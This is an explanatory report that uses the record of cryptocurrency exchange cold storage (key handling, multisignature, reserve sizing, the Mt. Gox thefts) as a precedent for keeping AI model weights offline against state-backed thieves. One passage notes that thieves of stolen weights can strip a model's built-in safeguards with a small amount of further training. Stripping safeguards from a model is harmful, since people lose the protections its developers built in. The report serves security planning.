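# Cryptocurrency cold storage as a precedent for keeping AI model weights offline

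## What is a cold wallet, and why compare it with a store of model weights?

Cold storage means keeping the secret keys that control cryptocurrency on equipment with no connection to the internet. Exchanges, the firms where people buy, sell and deposit coins, have kept most of their holdings this way since about 2011, under constant attack. AI developers hold secrets of similar value in their model weights, the files of learned numbers that make up a trained model, and security researchers have proposed keeping some of those files offline too. The exchanges' experience is a long and unusually public test of how well offline storage protects against determined thieves.

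### Coins, keys and the ledger

A bitcoin is an entry on a public ledger, the blockchain, rather than a file on somebody's computer. Thousands of computers keep copies of this ledger. *A Survey on Security and Privacy Issues of Bitcoin* (Conti, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) describes it as append-only, meaning that participants add new transactions at the end and leave the old ones unchanged. Each transaction sends coins received in an earlier transaction to a new address. In the survey's example, Bob has 50 coins from one past payment and wants to send 5 of them to Alice. He cannot spend part of the old entry, so his transaction spends all 50, sending 5 to Alice and 45 back to an address of his own.

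Bob can write that transaction because he has the private key, a secret number that lets its holder sign transactions that move the coins tied to it. His software computes a public key from the private key, and then an address from the public key, using calculations that nobody can feasibly reverse. To spend the coins, he publishes the public key and a signature, a number that his software derives from the private key and the transaction. Any computer on the network can check that the signature matches the public key, and the check fails if someone alters the amount or the destination after Bob has signed.

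The network does not verify Bob's identity or record his name, and no one calls him about an unusual payment. A thief who learns his key can therefore produce signatures as valid as Bob's. A thief can also steal without the key by tricking Bob into signing the wrong transaction.

Signed transactions wait until a miner, one of the computers that compete to extend the ledger, bundles them into a block. In Bitcoin this happens about every ten minutes. The miner has to find, by trial and error, a number that gives the block a fingerprint below a set target. This takes a great deal of computation, but other computers can check the answer in one step. Each block also contains the fingerprint of the block before it, so to erase an old payment, someone would have to redo the computation for its block and every later block faster than the rest of the network adds new ones. There is also no central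 operator who could cancel the payment. A confirmed transfer is therefore normally final, and a victim gets stolen coins back only if the thief returns them or someone later freezes or seizes them. Other cryptocurrencies reach agreement on the ledger by different means, but they use private keys in the same way.

A cryptocurrency exchange has to stop a theft before the signed transaction goes out, because it can't recall the payment afterward as a bank sometimes can. That is why exchanges put so much of their security effort into protecting their keys.

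### Hot and cold wallets

A wallet holds the keys to coins, not the coins themselves. Many owners leave their keys with a custodian, a firm that holds keys for other people, and most exchanges act as custodians for their customers. Custodians face much the same problem as a shopkeeper with cash. The shopkeeper needs some money in the till to give change, but anyone who reaches over the counter can grab it, so he keeps only the day's float there and locks the rest in a safe in the back office.

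With a hot wallet, internet-connected systems can use the keys to spend coins, usually without a person approving each payment. With a cold wallet, the custodian keeps the keys offline and uses them only through a deliberate, usually manual, procedure. An intruder who takes over an exchange's online systems can empty the hot wallet in minutes but should not be able to take the coins in the cold wallet.

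*The Problem With Cryptocurrency Custody* (Hackett, 2019) lists several forms of offline storage, including computers that stay disconnected from the internet, strips of paper in safety deposit boxes, and vaults inside granite mountains. Large custodians usually also divide the power to sign among several people or machines, through multisignature or threshold signing, so that no key holder (a person who approves transfers) can move the coins alone.

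Hackett's complaint is that these precautions make the coins harder to use. An owner whose keys are in a mountain cannot react to a sudden move in the market. Some networks also pay holders who use their coins to help run the network, and owners who keep their coins in cold storage miss that income. Nathan McCauley, whose company Anchor Labs was selling an alternative to cold storage, compared this to owning shares and never collecting the dividends. He had a commercial reason to say so, but the trade-off is real, and it explains why exchanges do not keep all their coins in cold storage.

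The exchange still has to use its cold wallet from time to time to refill its hot wallet. Each time, transaction details must reach the offline key and a signature must come back. This procedure can fail even when the key stays secret. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from a cold wallet of the exchange Bybit after compromising the signing interface, the software through which its key holders saw and approved transactions (Trail of Bits, *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack*, 2025).

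### Weights, checkpoints and models in service

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that it acquires in training. They start out more or less random, and the developer adjusts them over weeks or months of computation until the model does its task well. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* calls the result "just a large file of numbers on a server". *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, puts the size of the file at terabytes for the leading models, and cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The files are mostly in data centres, although *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, mentions that researchers sometimes still have weights on their own laptops.

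According to RAND, someone who steals a copy of a model's weights needs only two more things to run the model. One is the design of the network, which the thief might be able to infer from the structure of the weights. The other is computing power, which RAND priced in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). The thief can also get around the developer's rules. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, point out that many of a model's safeguards are part of the weights themselves, and that a relatively small amount of further training can remove them while leaving the model's abilities intact.

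A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Developers save checkpoints so that they don't lose the whole run if hardware fails, and so that they can go back to an earlier version if a later one turns out badly. Gekker and colleagues list returning to a known-safe checkpoint among the steps a developer may need to take after a security incident. A long project produces many checkpoints, and most of them are not in use at any given moment.

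A model that answers users' questions is in a different state, because its weights have to be in the memory of the chips that compute every answer. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a paper about training a model on machines scattered across the world, describes how weights move from one state to the other. The training machines publish each new checkpoint in pieces. Every machine that is going to run the model downloads the pieces, puts them together, and computes a checksum, a short fingerprint of the whole file, to compare with the one the trainers announced. If the two differ, the machine throws the file away and tries the next checkpoint, since the current one would probably be out of date before a second download could finish. The checkpoint is an ordinary file that could be kept on a disk in a locked room until the machine loads it and starts to serve answers.

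Encryption does not remove the difference. A developer can encrypt a stored file and keep the key elsewhere, but, as Gekker and colleagues note, the machine has to decrypt the weights to use them.

A checkpoint vault is an offline store for checkpoints that are not in use. RAND's report proposes something similar at SL5, the highest of its five levels of defence for model weights, where all weights except those in production use would sit on a network with no connection to the outside world. The report ranks the levels by the attackers they can probably stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 professionals who make opportunistic attempts, and SL3 criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. SL4 is meant to stop the ordinary operations of leading state agencies, and SL5 the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

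RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of a detailed standard, aims to enable developers to reach it by 2028 or 2029. The plan is more ambitious than a vault because it also puts training and the developer's own use of its models on the disconnected network.

How much a vault could protect depends on which weights thieves want. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, identifies the weights produced by post-training, the last stage of training, as an attacker's likely most immediate target. Those weights are often in service and so cannot go offline. A vault could still hold finished models awaiting release, retired models, and the intermediate checkpoints of both.

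### The comparison

Private keys and model weights are both highly valuable digital secrets that state-backed thieves want. An owner who keeps either one offline can't use it during that time.

There is stronger evidence that states want to steal coins than that they want to steal weights. The blogger mrdecentralize observed in *Bybit's $1.46B Loss* that most analysis of the theft pointed to North Korean actors. For AI, Gekker and colleagues cite North Korean operatives who used stolen identities to get technology jobs at American companies, and a former Google engineer whom a US court convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. Neither example is a theft of weights. Those who plan for SL5 nevertheless assume that weight thefts will come, and on a large scale. Thiergart and colleagues describe an adversary with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people,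 several years and up to $1 billion. The Bybit thieves took more than $1 billion in one operation, so a state that steals for income already has reason to spend heavily on attacking custodians.

Very few people have drawn this comparison in print. The most serious attempt is *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, an essay by the AI policy researcher Brundage against the view that no company can protect AI systems from capable states. His main example is the private keys of root certificate authorities, the organisations whose signatures browsers rely on to recognise genuine websites. He writes that those keys would be worth billions to a thief, and that their owners routinely keep them safe. He notes that attackers usually get in through a software flaw or by deceiving people, and seldom by breaking into a deep vault. He thinks good hardware and software could bring the security of weights closer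 to that of a vault. Few people need direct access to either weights or keys.

Brundage mentions cryptocurrency only in a reference to Zcash, one of the smaller coins, and he does not look at how exchanges lost money. Exchanges are a harder case than a root certificate authority, which can leave its most important key untouched for long periods. An exchange's customers want to withdraw money every day, and anyone who steals its key can take the funds immediately.

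Gekker and colleagues make a narrower comparison, between a proposed tamper-resistant device for running models and the hardware security modules that already protect cryptographic keys. They expect the AI device to be much harder to build because it would have to enclose something close to a full AI processor. Other sources use the comparison as a slogan. Stormy AI's marketing blog likens weights to cryptocurrency private keys, and Chainscore Labs' *the cost of centralized control over ai model weights* calls a central server full of weights a "Mt. Gox for AI intelligence", after the early bitcoin exchange that collapsed in 2014. No published study appears to treat exchange custody as a precedent for storing weights, so the comparison is an inference from two separate records.

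The comparison is still worth making because the record for model weights is so thin. In 2024 RAND could point to only one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. RAND's security levels rest largely on interviews with 32 experts, who mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. There are few public incidents to settle the disagreement. Many of the national security specialists RAND interviewed said that the great majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and Gekker and colleagues report that when one AI organisation discovers an attack, the others often don't learn of it until it happens again.

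Custodians have had less chance to keep thefts quiet, because stolen coins move across a public ledger and customers notice when withdrawals stop. More than a decade of large losses has therefore left a public record of dates, amounts and, in some cases, causes. The record is biased because failed attacks usually leave no mark on the ledger, so it is more useful for learning how offline storage fails than for estimating how often it withstands attack.

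The first question is whether keeping keys offline stopped thieves at the exchanges, or mainly diverted them to the hot wallets, the staff and the software around the keys. The second is whether the answer also applies to model weights, which a thief can copy without anything going missing, and which are useless until a working machine loads them.

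## How does an exchange keep most of its assets offline and still pay withdrawals?

An exchange can keep most of its coins offline because most of its business doesn't require blockchain transactions. When one customer sells bitcoin to another, the exchange changes two balances in its own database and the coins stay where they are. It has to sign a transaction only when it sends coins to an outside address, and on an ordinary day new deposits offset much of that outflow. A fairly small hot wallet can therefore cover withdrawals between refills from the cold wallet.

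A withdrawal takes hours from cold storage, compared with seconds or minutes from hot storage, according to Armstrong (2019) in *Busting Myths About Cryptocurrency Custody*. He was chief executive of Coinbase, an American exchange that offered both, and added that some owners may want withdrawals to be difficult.

### Creating the key and its backups

Takei and Shudo's *Pragmatic Analysis of Key Management for Cryptocurrency Custodians* describes each step of a cold wallet procedure they call Extreme-Cold, from the creation of the key to the final payment. It is a reference design that exchanges may not follow in every detail, but Takei had worked for custodians.

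Staff do this work in a locked, windowless, unmarked room. Cameras record it, a metal detector keeps out phones and other electronics, and access controls prevent anyone from being inside alone. The custodian has at least two such rooms in different places, so that a fire or a vengeful employee cannot destroy every copy of the key.

Each room contains an ordinary computer from which the custodian has removed the battery, disk, sound hardware and networking parts. Without a disk, the computer loses everything in its memory when the power goes off. The custodian removes the sound hardware because a disconnected computer can still leak secrets through noise. Before each use, staff check the software's fingerprint to make sure nobody has changed the software.

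To create a key, all the key holders meet in one of the rooms. The computer picks a very large random number as the private key and calculates the public key from it. An attacker who can predict how the computer picks its numbers can work out the private key without going near the room. Thieves have stolen coins from wallets with weak keys.

The computer then splits the private key into shares, one for each key holder. Takei and Shudo use a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, which is safer than cutting the key in half because someone with one half would have only the other half left to guess. In its simplest form, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each share is another point on that line. Suppose the key is 7 and the line rises by 3 at every step. The shares are then 10 at step one, 13 at step two and 16 at step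 three. Any two of these points fix the line and give back the 7, but one is not enough because many lines pass through a single point. If the custodian wants to require three shares, it uses a parabola, which takes three points to fix. Real systems do the same arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that a single share gives no information about the key.

Each share goes onto at least two USB sticks in a tamper-evident bag, which is stored in a locker compartment that only its key holder can open. The computer saves the public key, erases its memory and switches off, and the key holders carry duplicate sets of shares to the other rooms. If anything goes wrong during this process, the custodian can discard the key and make another without losing any coins, because the address doesn't hold any yet. Finally, the custodian can send a small amount to the new address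 and withdraw it again before sending more.

Takei and Shudo advise custodians never to destroy a key deliberately, even an old one. Nobody can close a blockchain address, so a customer might send coins to it years later.

### Signing a transfer offline

Moving coins into the cold wallet requires none of these steps, because the sender needs only the wallet's address. The exchange can automatically send surplus coins there from the hot wallet, but it needs the offline key to take them out again.

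One key holder first prepares the transaction outside the room, on an online computer with an up-to-date copy of the ledger. The transaction specifies the coins, the amount and the destination, but is not yet signed. The computer prints it as a QR code, preferably with the details in readable text beside the code so that the other key holders can check them.

The required number of key holders then take the paper into the room, and nobody enters or leaves until they have finished. The offline computer scans the code with its camera. The key holders check the amount and destination, then load their shares. The computer reassembles the private key, signs the transaction and prints it as a second QR code. The key holders switch the computer off, which erases the key, and take the second code outside, where an online computer scans it and broadcasts the transaction to the network.

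A USB stick that carries transactions between an online computer and an offline one can also bring in malware. Paper is slow, but a QR code printed on it holds at most about three kilobytes, which leaves little room for malware.

A thief who steals the second sheet of paper gains almost nothing, since the signature is valid only for the payment that the key holders approved. He gains much more by changing the transaction before it reaches the room, so that the key holders sign a payment to him. Deloitte Tohmatsu's *Cybersecurity Issues and Countermeasures in Crypto-Asset-Related Businesses* (2026), a study for Japan's financial regulator, found several thefts in which the attackers abused the owner's signing process instead of stealing the keys. Takei and Shudo recommend checking the signed transaction as well as the unsigned one, in case the signing computer has altered the destination.

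### Keys on connected machines

An exchange pays withdrawals from a hot wallet so that people don't have to gather in a locked room to sign each one. The exchange's software first checks each request, including for signs of financial crime, which can take several hours. It then sends the payment to an internal signing service, which approves it by signing the transaction automatically.

Some custodians keep the keys for this in a hardware security module, a sealed device that signs data without releasing the key. According to Takei and Shudo, a module erases the code that unlocks its storage as soon as it detects tampering. An administrator can restore that code from an outside backup after checking the device. The better models often cost more than $10,000 each and hold tens of thousands of keys, which can be too few for an exchange that gives every customer a separate deposit address. Few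 certified models supported the signature methods that cryptocurrencies use, mainly because the US government approved those methods only in 2023.

A hardware security module makes a key very hard to copy. It protects much less against an intruder who takes over the system that sends it requests, because he can send it signing requests himself. Armstrong, who was selling cold storage at the time, correctly argued that these modules can come close to cold storage but cannot match it, because a remote attacker would also need some physical attack to reach a disconnected key.

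Custodians can also put another wallet, often called a warm wallet, between the hot and cold ones. Its keys are on connected machines, but people have to approve each transfer. Porechna (2026) describes one such arrangement in *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures*. Each key holder signs the proposed transfer with a personal key. A program checks these signatures against the custodian's rules, and once enough people have approved, it signs the blockchain transaction with a master key inside a hardware security module. The custodian can require more approvals for larger amounts. Staff can approve transfers from their desks, so they can refill the hot wallet quickly and open the cold wallet less often. However, an attacker can get a transfer approved by stealing enough of the personal keys or by changing the program that counts the approvals.

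### Multisignature and threshold signing

In Extreme-Cold, the complete private key briefly exists on one computer, so the key holders have to trust that computer. Multisignature and threshold signing both avoid this.

Multisignature divides control of the coins among several keys. Under a 3-of-5 rule, five holders each have a key, and the network accepts a transaction only if at least three of them sign it. They can sign in different cities and on different kinds of device. Bitcoin has this feature built in, but Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency network, does not. Owners there usually put their coins in a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that counts the signatures. The contract can apply other rules too, and Trail of Bits' *Safer cold storage on Ethereum* (2025) recommends a second group of key holders who can change those rules but cannot move any coins. However, the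 contract's software can have flaws, and in 2017 a flaw in Parity, a popular contract wallet, froze its users' funds.

Threshold signing uses a single key that no machine ever holds in full. The arithmetic is simplest for a Schnorr signature, one of the two types that Bitcoin accepts. The main part of the signature is a number

s = r + e × x

where x is the private key, r is a random number for one-time use, and e is a number that anyone can calculate from the transaction and some public values. Suppose that one machine holds x₁ and another holds x₂, and that these add up to x. Each machine also picks its own random number, r₁ or r₂. The first calculates r₁ + e × x₁, the second calculates r₂ + e × x₂, and the two results add up to a valid s. Neither machine learns the other's share, because the random number hides it. When only some of the machines need to take part, they use Shamir's shares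 in place of a simple sum. Bitcoin's older signature type takes more messages back and forth, because its formula also divides by the random number.

Threshold signing produces one ordinary signature, so it also works on blockchains that have no multisignature feature. The transaction stays the same size however many machines take part, whereas a multisignature transaction on Bitcoin grows with each signature. But multisignature shows which keys approved a payment, which helps when something goes wrong.

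The two methods also differ after a partial theft. Porechna explains that the machines in a threshold scheme can refresh their shares by calculating a new set for the same key and discarding the old ones. A thief who stole one share before the refresh then has to start again. With multisignature, a stolen key remains useful to the thief until the owner replaces it, which on Bitcoin means moving the coins to a new address.

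Takei and Shudo thought in 2024 that threshold signing needed more study before custodians adopted it, because researchers kept finding attacks and some versions did not check their inputs properly. Custodians have adopted it anyway, and Porechna called it the standard mechanism in 2026. Coinbase says it uses threshold signing in its offline facilities, according to a Taiwanese news report, 品傳媒's *Coinbase稱逾99%客戶資產存冷錢包 幣安駭案後強調未受波及* (2026).

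Quantum computers may force custodians to reconsider threshold signing. They could eventually break the signatures that most cryptocurrencies use now, so blockchains will need new ones. Porechna points out that producing hash-based signatures, one of the main candidates, with threshold signing takes too much computation to be practical, because the machines would have to calculate the hash function jointly. Multisignature avoids this problem, since each key holder produces an ordinary signature. The technical obstacle is real, although Porechna works for a company, EternaX Labs, and the paper proposes a replacement for threshold signing.

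### The odds of theft and of being locked out

Suppose that an attacker has a probability p of obtaining each key, and that success with one key makes success with the others no more likely. His chance of getting at least m of the n keys is

P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = m to k = n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k keys out of n. Take a 3-of-5 rule and a 5% chance for each key. There are 10 ways to choose three keys, so the chance of getting exactly three is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.113%. Getting four or five adds another 0.003%. The total is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a wallet with a single key.

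But an owner who loses three of the five keys can no longer spend the coins. If the owner also has a 5% chance of losing each key, the same formula gives the chance of a lockout. The table shows both risks under each rule.

| Rule | Attacker gets enough keys | Owner loses too many keys |
|---|---|---|
| Single key | 5% | 5% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| 2-of-5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
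| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

A 5-of-5 rule makes theft extremely unlikely, but the owner has almost a one in four chance of losing everything by accident. Backups reduce the risk of accidental loss but make theft easier. Suppose the owner of a 3-of-5 wallet makes a second copy of each key and keeps it elsewhere, with the same 5% risks. The chance of a lockout drops to about one in six million, but an attacker now has two places to look for each key, so the chance of theft rises from 0.12% to about 0.8%.

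Takei and Shudo use a similar calculation for dishonest employees, with p as the chance that any one of them attempts fraud. They warn that p probably varies between employees, since they differ in pay and rank and some are friends. The calculation also fails if one trick can deceive several key holders at once, as happened at Bybit.

### How much to keep in the hot wallet

The hot wallet has to cover withdrawals until the next refill. Takei and Shudo describe regular transfers from the cold wallet, with extra ones when the hot balance falls below a set level. The exchange therefore needs to know how large net withdrawals (withdrawals minus deposits) could get before its key holders can transfer more coins.

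Take an exchange that holds $10 billion. Its net withdrawals average zero, with a standard deviation of $50 million a day, and it wants to be 99.9% sure of having enough for three days. If each day is independent of the others and follows a normal distribution, the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of days. Over three days it is $50 million × √3, or about $87 million. A normal variable stays below 3.09 standard deviations above its average 99.9% of the time, so the exchange needs

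3.09 × $50 million × √3 ≈ $268 million

or 2.7% of its holdings. The other 97.3% can stay offline.

Faster refills reduce this amount. If the key holders can always deliver within one day, the exchange needs only about $155 million online. Raising the target from 99.9% to 99.99% adds only about $54 million, because the calculation assumes that withdrawals follow a normal distribution, in which extreme days are very rare. With real customers, extreme days are more common.

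Customers tend to withdraw at the same time. Bad news on Monday may still worry them on Tuesday, and Takei and Shudo note that unplanned refills usually come when prices are unstable. If withdrawals were perfectly correlated across all three days, the exchange would need $464 million. The real need is probably between that and the lower figure, but a careful exchange would plan for an amount closer to $464 million.

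The calculation also treats the whole hot wallet as one pool of money, although an exchange cannot pay a bitcoin withdrawal with ether, the coin of the Ethereum network. Suppose the same business is split equally among four coins whose withdrawals vary independently. Each coin's daily withdrawals then have a standard deviation of $25 million, and each coin needs its own reserve of about $134 million. The reserves total $535 million, twice the original figure.

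Binance, the world's largest exchange, had a real run in November 2026, when it reopened withdrawals after a record theft. According to CBS News' *Binance customers withdraw more than $4.6 billion after crypto heist* (2026), customers withdrew over $4.6 billion and deposited just over $1 billion. The net outflow was $3.64 billion, or 2.1% of the exchange's $171 billion in assets. The same percentage of the $10 billion exchange's assets would be about $213 million, which its $268 million reserve would cover.

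The normal model still looks poor. Binance's figure came about a day after withdrawals resumed, and under the example's assumptions, a day that bad should happen less than once in 250 years. The comparison is a little unfair because some customers had been waiting to withdraw since the exchange stopped transactions. But the theft caused that pause, and exchanges have to plan for days like that.

### What exchanges keep offline, and what regulators require

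South Korea requires exchanges to keep at least 80% of customers' coins in cold storage. Japan requires more than 95%, according to Takei and Shudo. Under the Korean rule, the exchange in the example could keep up to $2 billion in hot wallets, more than seven times the $268 million it needs. Under the Japanese rule, it could keep just under $500 million. That is enough for the simple case but not for the version with four separate coins, so an exchange in Japan might have to refill its hot wallets more often than every three days.

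Most of the exchanges with published figures keep far more offline than South Korea requires. At the end of September 2026, Upbit had 99.17% of its customers' coins in cold storage, Bithumb 94.76% and Coinone 85%, according to figures that the country's financial supervisor gave a member of parliament and 品傳媒 reported. After the Binance theft, Coinbase said that it kept over 99% in cold storage and that it adjusts its hot wallets to match demand for withdrawals.

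If the exchange in the example kept only 1% of its assets, or $100 million, in its hot wallet, it would have to be able to refill the wallet within about ten hours to stay 99.9% sure of paying withdrawals. That is possible if withdrawals from cold storage take hours, as Armstrong wrote, and easier if many customers are long-term investors who seldom withdraw.

The shares are hard to compare because countries and companies define cold storage differently. Japan counts only devices that have never been connected to the internet, so a device that has to go online once for activation does not qualify. Takei and Shudo credit this strict rule with protecting customers in Japan when the exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. FTX's own management had misused customers' money, so the rule helped against insiders as well as outside thieves.

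The worldwide share of coins in cold storage seems to have risen a great deal. Takei recalls that in the early days an exchange might run on a single online wallet. EconoTimes' *92.80% of Identified Exchange Bitcoin (BTC) Reserves Are Held in Cold Wallets* (2026) gives that figure for late November 2026, up from roughly 36% at the start of 2020, but does not name the source of its data. Some of the increase may have come from exchanges moving coins out of deposit addresses, the separate addresses where customers' coins first arrive. These now hold less than 1% of the total but may once have held much more.

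The estimate also conflicts with the Korean figures. According to EconoTimes, Upbit's hot wallets held 77,000 bitcoins, worth about $4.6 billion at the time. If that were only 0.83% of Upbit's holdings, as the supervisor's figure implies, Upbit would have held more than $550 billion, over three times as much as Binance. Upbit could have moved coins online between September and November, but that would have been a strange response to the Binance theft, after which South Korean regulators told exchanges to strengthen their cold storage.

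More likely, somebody mislabelled the addresses. The blockchain shows how many coins an address holds and how often they move, but not whether the key is in a vault or on a server. Outside analysts have to guess from the pattern of payments, so they can mistake a cold wallet that sends coins often for a hot one. If all of Upbit's 77,000 bitcoins were really in cold storage, the worldwide share would be about 95%.

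## Why did Mt. Gox, Coincheck and the Ronin bridge lose their holdings?

Thieves took more than 600,000 bitcoins from the exchange Mt. Gox between 2011 and 2013, 523 million coins of the currency NEM from the exchange Coincheck in January 2018, and about $615 million from the Ronin bridge in March 2022. Each time, the thieves used keys on machines that an intruder could reach over a network. Mt. Gox also had a cold wallet, which its staff probably emptied without realising anything was wrong. Coincheck had not put its NEM in a cold wallet. Ronin, a service for moving coins between two blockchains, had to pay out automatically, so it was never meant to be a cold wallet.

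### Mt. Gox and the copied wallet file

Jed McCaleb founded Mt. Gox in 2010 and sold it in March 2011 to Mark Karpelès, who ran it from Tokyo. It became the world's largest bitcoin exchange. The most detailed account of its losses comes from WizSec, a group of unpaid investigators led by Kim Nilsson.

Mt. Gox already owed more than it held when Karpelès bought it, according to Nilsson (2018). On 1 March 2011, thieves copied wallet.dat, the file in which Bitcoin software kept its private keys, from the exchange's server and took 80,000 bitcoins. WizSec (2020) calculated that this was about a third of all customers' deposits. McCaleb, who had owned the exchange before him, told Karpelès two days later, and the exchange kept paying withdrawals from new deposits. In May, Mt. Gox put 300,000 bitcoins in a wallet off its main server, but on a network drive that anyone could open. A thief took them,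 then got nervous and returned them for a 1% fee. In September, an intruder who could edit the exchange's database raised some account balances and withdrew about 77,500 bitcoins.

The largest theft also began that September, with another copy of wallet.dat. The thief started taking coins on 1 October 2011 and had about 630,000 by mid-2013, according to WizSec's *Breaking open the MtGox case, part 1* (2017). The original file stayed in place, so Mt. Gox's software kept using the same keys.

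Nilsson's evidence that someone copied the keys is where the thief's change went. When Bitcoin software makes a payment, it sends the leftover coins to a new address belonging to the payer, as Bob's did with his 45 coins. The software of the time created a queue of 100 of these addresses in advance, so that an owner who restored a backup would still have the keys to recent change. Anyone who ran a copy of the file would work through the same queue. The change from the thief's first 100 transactions went to exactly the addresses that were in Mt. Gox's queue at about 21:30 UTC on 11 September 2011, which is hard to explain unless the thief had a copy of the file.

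The shared queue also corrupted Mt. Gox's books. Mt. Gox had given some of the addresses to customers for their deposits, so when the thief's change arrived there, the exchange's software credited 48 customers with a total of 44,300 bitcoins they had not deposited. WizSec found that most of this money left the exchange quickly, without the recipients reporting the error. Mt. Gox recovered some of it but lost about 30,000 bitcoins.

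The stolen file contained up to 100,000 of the about four million keys Mt. Gox eventually had. The thief could spend only coins that were at those keys' addresses or arrived there later, so he took less and less as the exchange created new addresses. If Mt. Gox had noticed the theft in the first weeks, it could have moved its coins to new keys and prevented most of the loss.

### How the cold wallet ran out

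Mt. Gox kept its reserves in paper wallets, as Nilsson described in *The missing MtGox bitcoins* (2015). Staff had printed the keys in advance and locked them away. The exchange's software automatically sent surplus coins to these wallets, filling one after another. When the hot wallet ran low, an employee took out one of the paper wallets and scanned it, which brought that wallet's coins back online.

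Nilsson suggests that staff used up the reserves by unknowingly replacing what the thief stole. Suppose that customers deposit 1,000 bitcoins in a week and withdraw 1,000, but the thief takes 300 of the deposits. The hot wallet ends the week 300 short, and staff refill it from the paper wallets, thinking that customers withdrew more than they deposited. After ten such weeks, staff have moved 3,000 bitcoins out of cold storage, and the thief has never needed the cold keys.

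Nilsson offers this only as a possibility. He knew little about how Mt. Gox handled the paper, and he allows that someone with access to the building could have copied it, or that the exchange could have created the keys badly. A strategy document leaked in February 2014 supports the refill explanation, stating that the cold storage had "been wiped out due to a leak in the hot wallet", as Vice reported. However, CoinDesk's *Mt. Gox Allegedly Loses $350 Million in Bitcoin* reports that people outside the exchange's management appear to have written the document.

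In *Russian Nationals Charged With Hacking One Cryptocurrency Exchange And Illicitly Operating Another*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that intruders got into a server in Japan that held both Mt. Gox's wallets and their private keys, and took the vast majority of customers' bitcoins. It does not mention cold storage. If this is right, the intruders did not have to break into the cold wallet, because staff had either brought most of the reserves back online or never taken them offline.

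### Checking the books against the ledger

Mt. Gox could have found the theft with a simple comparison. Trades between customers do not change what an exchange owes them in total, so it should hold

customers' deposits − customers' withdrawals + the exchange's own coins

and it can compare this total with the coins at its addresses on the public ledger. Accountants call this reconciliation.

Nilsson's group did the comparison from outside the exchange, using a log of Mt. Gox's deposits and withdrawals that was leaked in March 2014. The group matched the log's dates and amounts to transactions on the ledger, identified about two million addresses belonging to the exchange, and looked for payments missing from the log. They found a small gap between expected and actual holdings in August 2011. By the end of that year it had grown to several hundred thousand bitcoins, and by the middle of 2013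 Mt. Gox had almost nothing left to spend. The exchange already had the log and the addresses, so it could have run the same check every night. This was probably the cheapest safeguard that Mt. Gox lacked, but it depends on a public ledger, which doesn't exist for copies of model weights.

Nilsson thinks secrecy explains why nobody did a proper audit. Karpelès had not told customers about the missing 80,000 bitcoins, and an audit would have revealed the loss. After a publicly known hack in June 2011, he moved 424,242 bitcoins in a single transaction to prove the exchange still had them. The transfer showed how much Mt. Gox held but not how much it owed.

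Karpelès also tried to cover the shortfall by trading. A program inside the exchange, nicknamed Willy by outsiders, used invented money to shift debts from one currency to another. Nilsson estimates that this lost another $51.6 million and 22,800 bitcoins. According to Fortune, Karpelès admitted in court to running the program but disputed that it was illegal.

In March 2019 the Tokyo District Court convicted Karpelès of tampering with financial records, apparently to hide losses to hackers, and cleared him of embezzlement, as Bloomberg reported in *Former Mt. Gox CEO Mark Karpeles Gets Suspended Jail Term*. He was not on trial for the disappearance of the coins. He plainly knew about some of the losses, but it is much less clear that he knew about the main theft while it was happening. Nilsson describes that theft as "seemingly never noticed".

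Mt. Gox closed its website on 25 February 2014, almost two years and five months after that theft began. It had also lost track of coins it still owned. On 7 March, a week after applying for court protection from its creditors, the company found 199,999.99 bitcoins in an old wallet it had believed to be empty. MtGox's *Announcement Regarding The Balance Of Bitcoin Held By The Company* (2014) reduced the estimated loss from about 850,000 bitcoins to 650,000. Regular reconciliation would have found these coins years earlier.

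### What remains disputed about Mt. Gox

Mt. Gox at first blamed a "bug in the bitcoin system", according to a court filing quoted in Finberg's *MtGox Posts Court Documents* (2014). The leaked strategy document specifically cited transaction malleability, a weakness that let outsiders change a payment's identifier before it entered the ledger. An exchange that searched for the old identifier might conclude that the payment had failed and send the money again. This explanation does not fit the main theft well, because the suspicious payments that Nilsson traced had no withdrawal requests behind them. Malleability also would not explain why the bitcoin left over from the thief's payments went to addresses in the order of Mt. Gox's own queue.

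The amounts are also uncertain. The prosecutors allege that the thieves took at least 647,000 bitcoins between September 2011 and at least May 2014. The end date is odd because the exchange had closed by then, and WizSec found that the theft had almost stopped by mid-2013. WizSec's figure of 630,000 covers only one of many incidents, so its closeness to the company's overall shortfall of 650,000 is partly a coincidence. Nilsson estimates that all the incidents together lost about 865,000 bitcoins, out of about 950,000 in customers' balances and 100,000 in the company's own revenues. That leaves 185,000, which roughly matches the 200,000 or so that remained. But the company had put customers' balances at only 750,000.

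No court has published findings on who stole the Mt. Gox coins. US prosecutors charged two Russians, Alexey Bilyuchenko and Aleksandr Verner, with conspiring to launder them, and allege that they also took part in the break-in. WizSec had earlier traced much of the money to a third Russian, Alexander Vinnik, but called him a launderer, not the thief.

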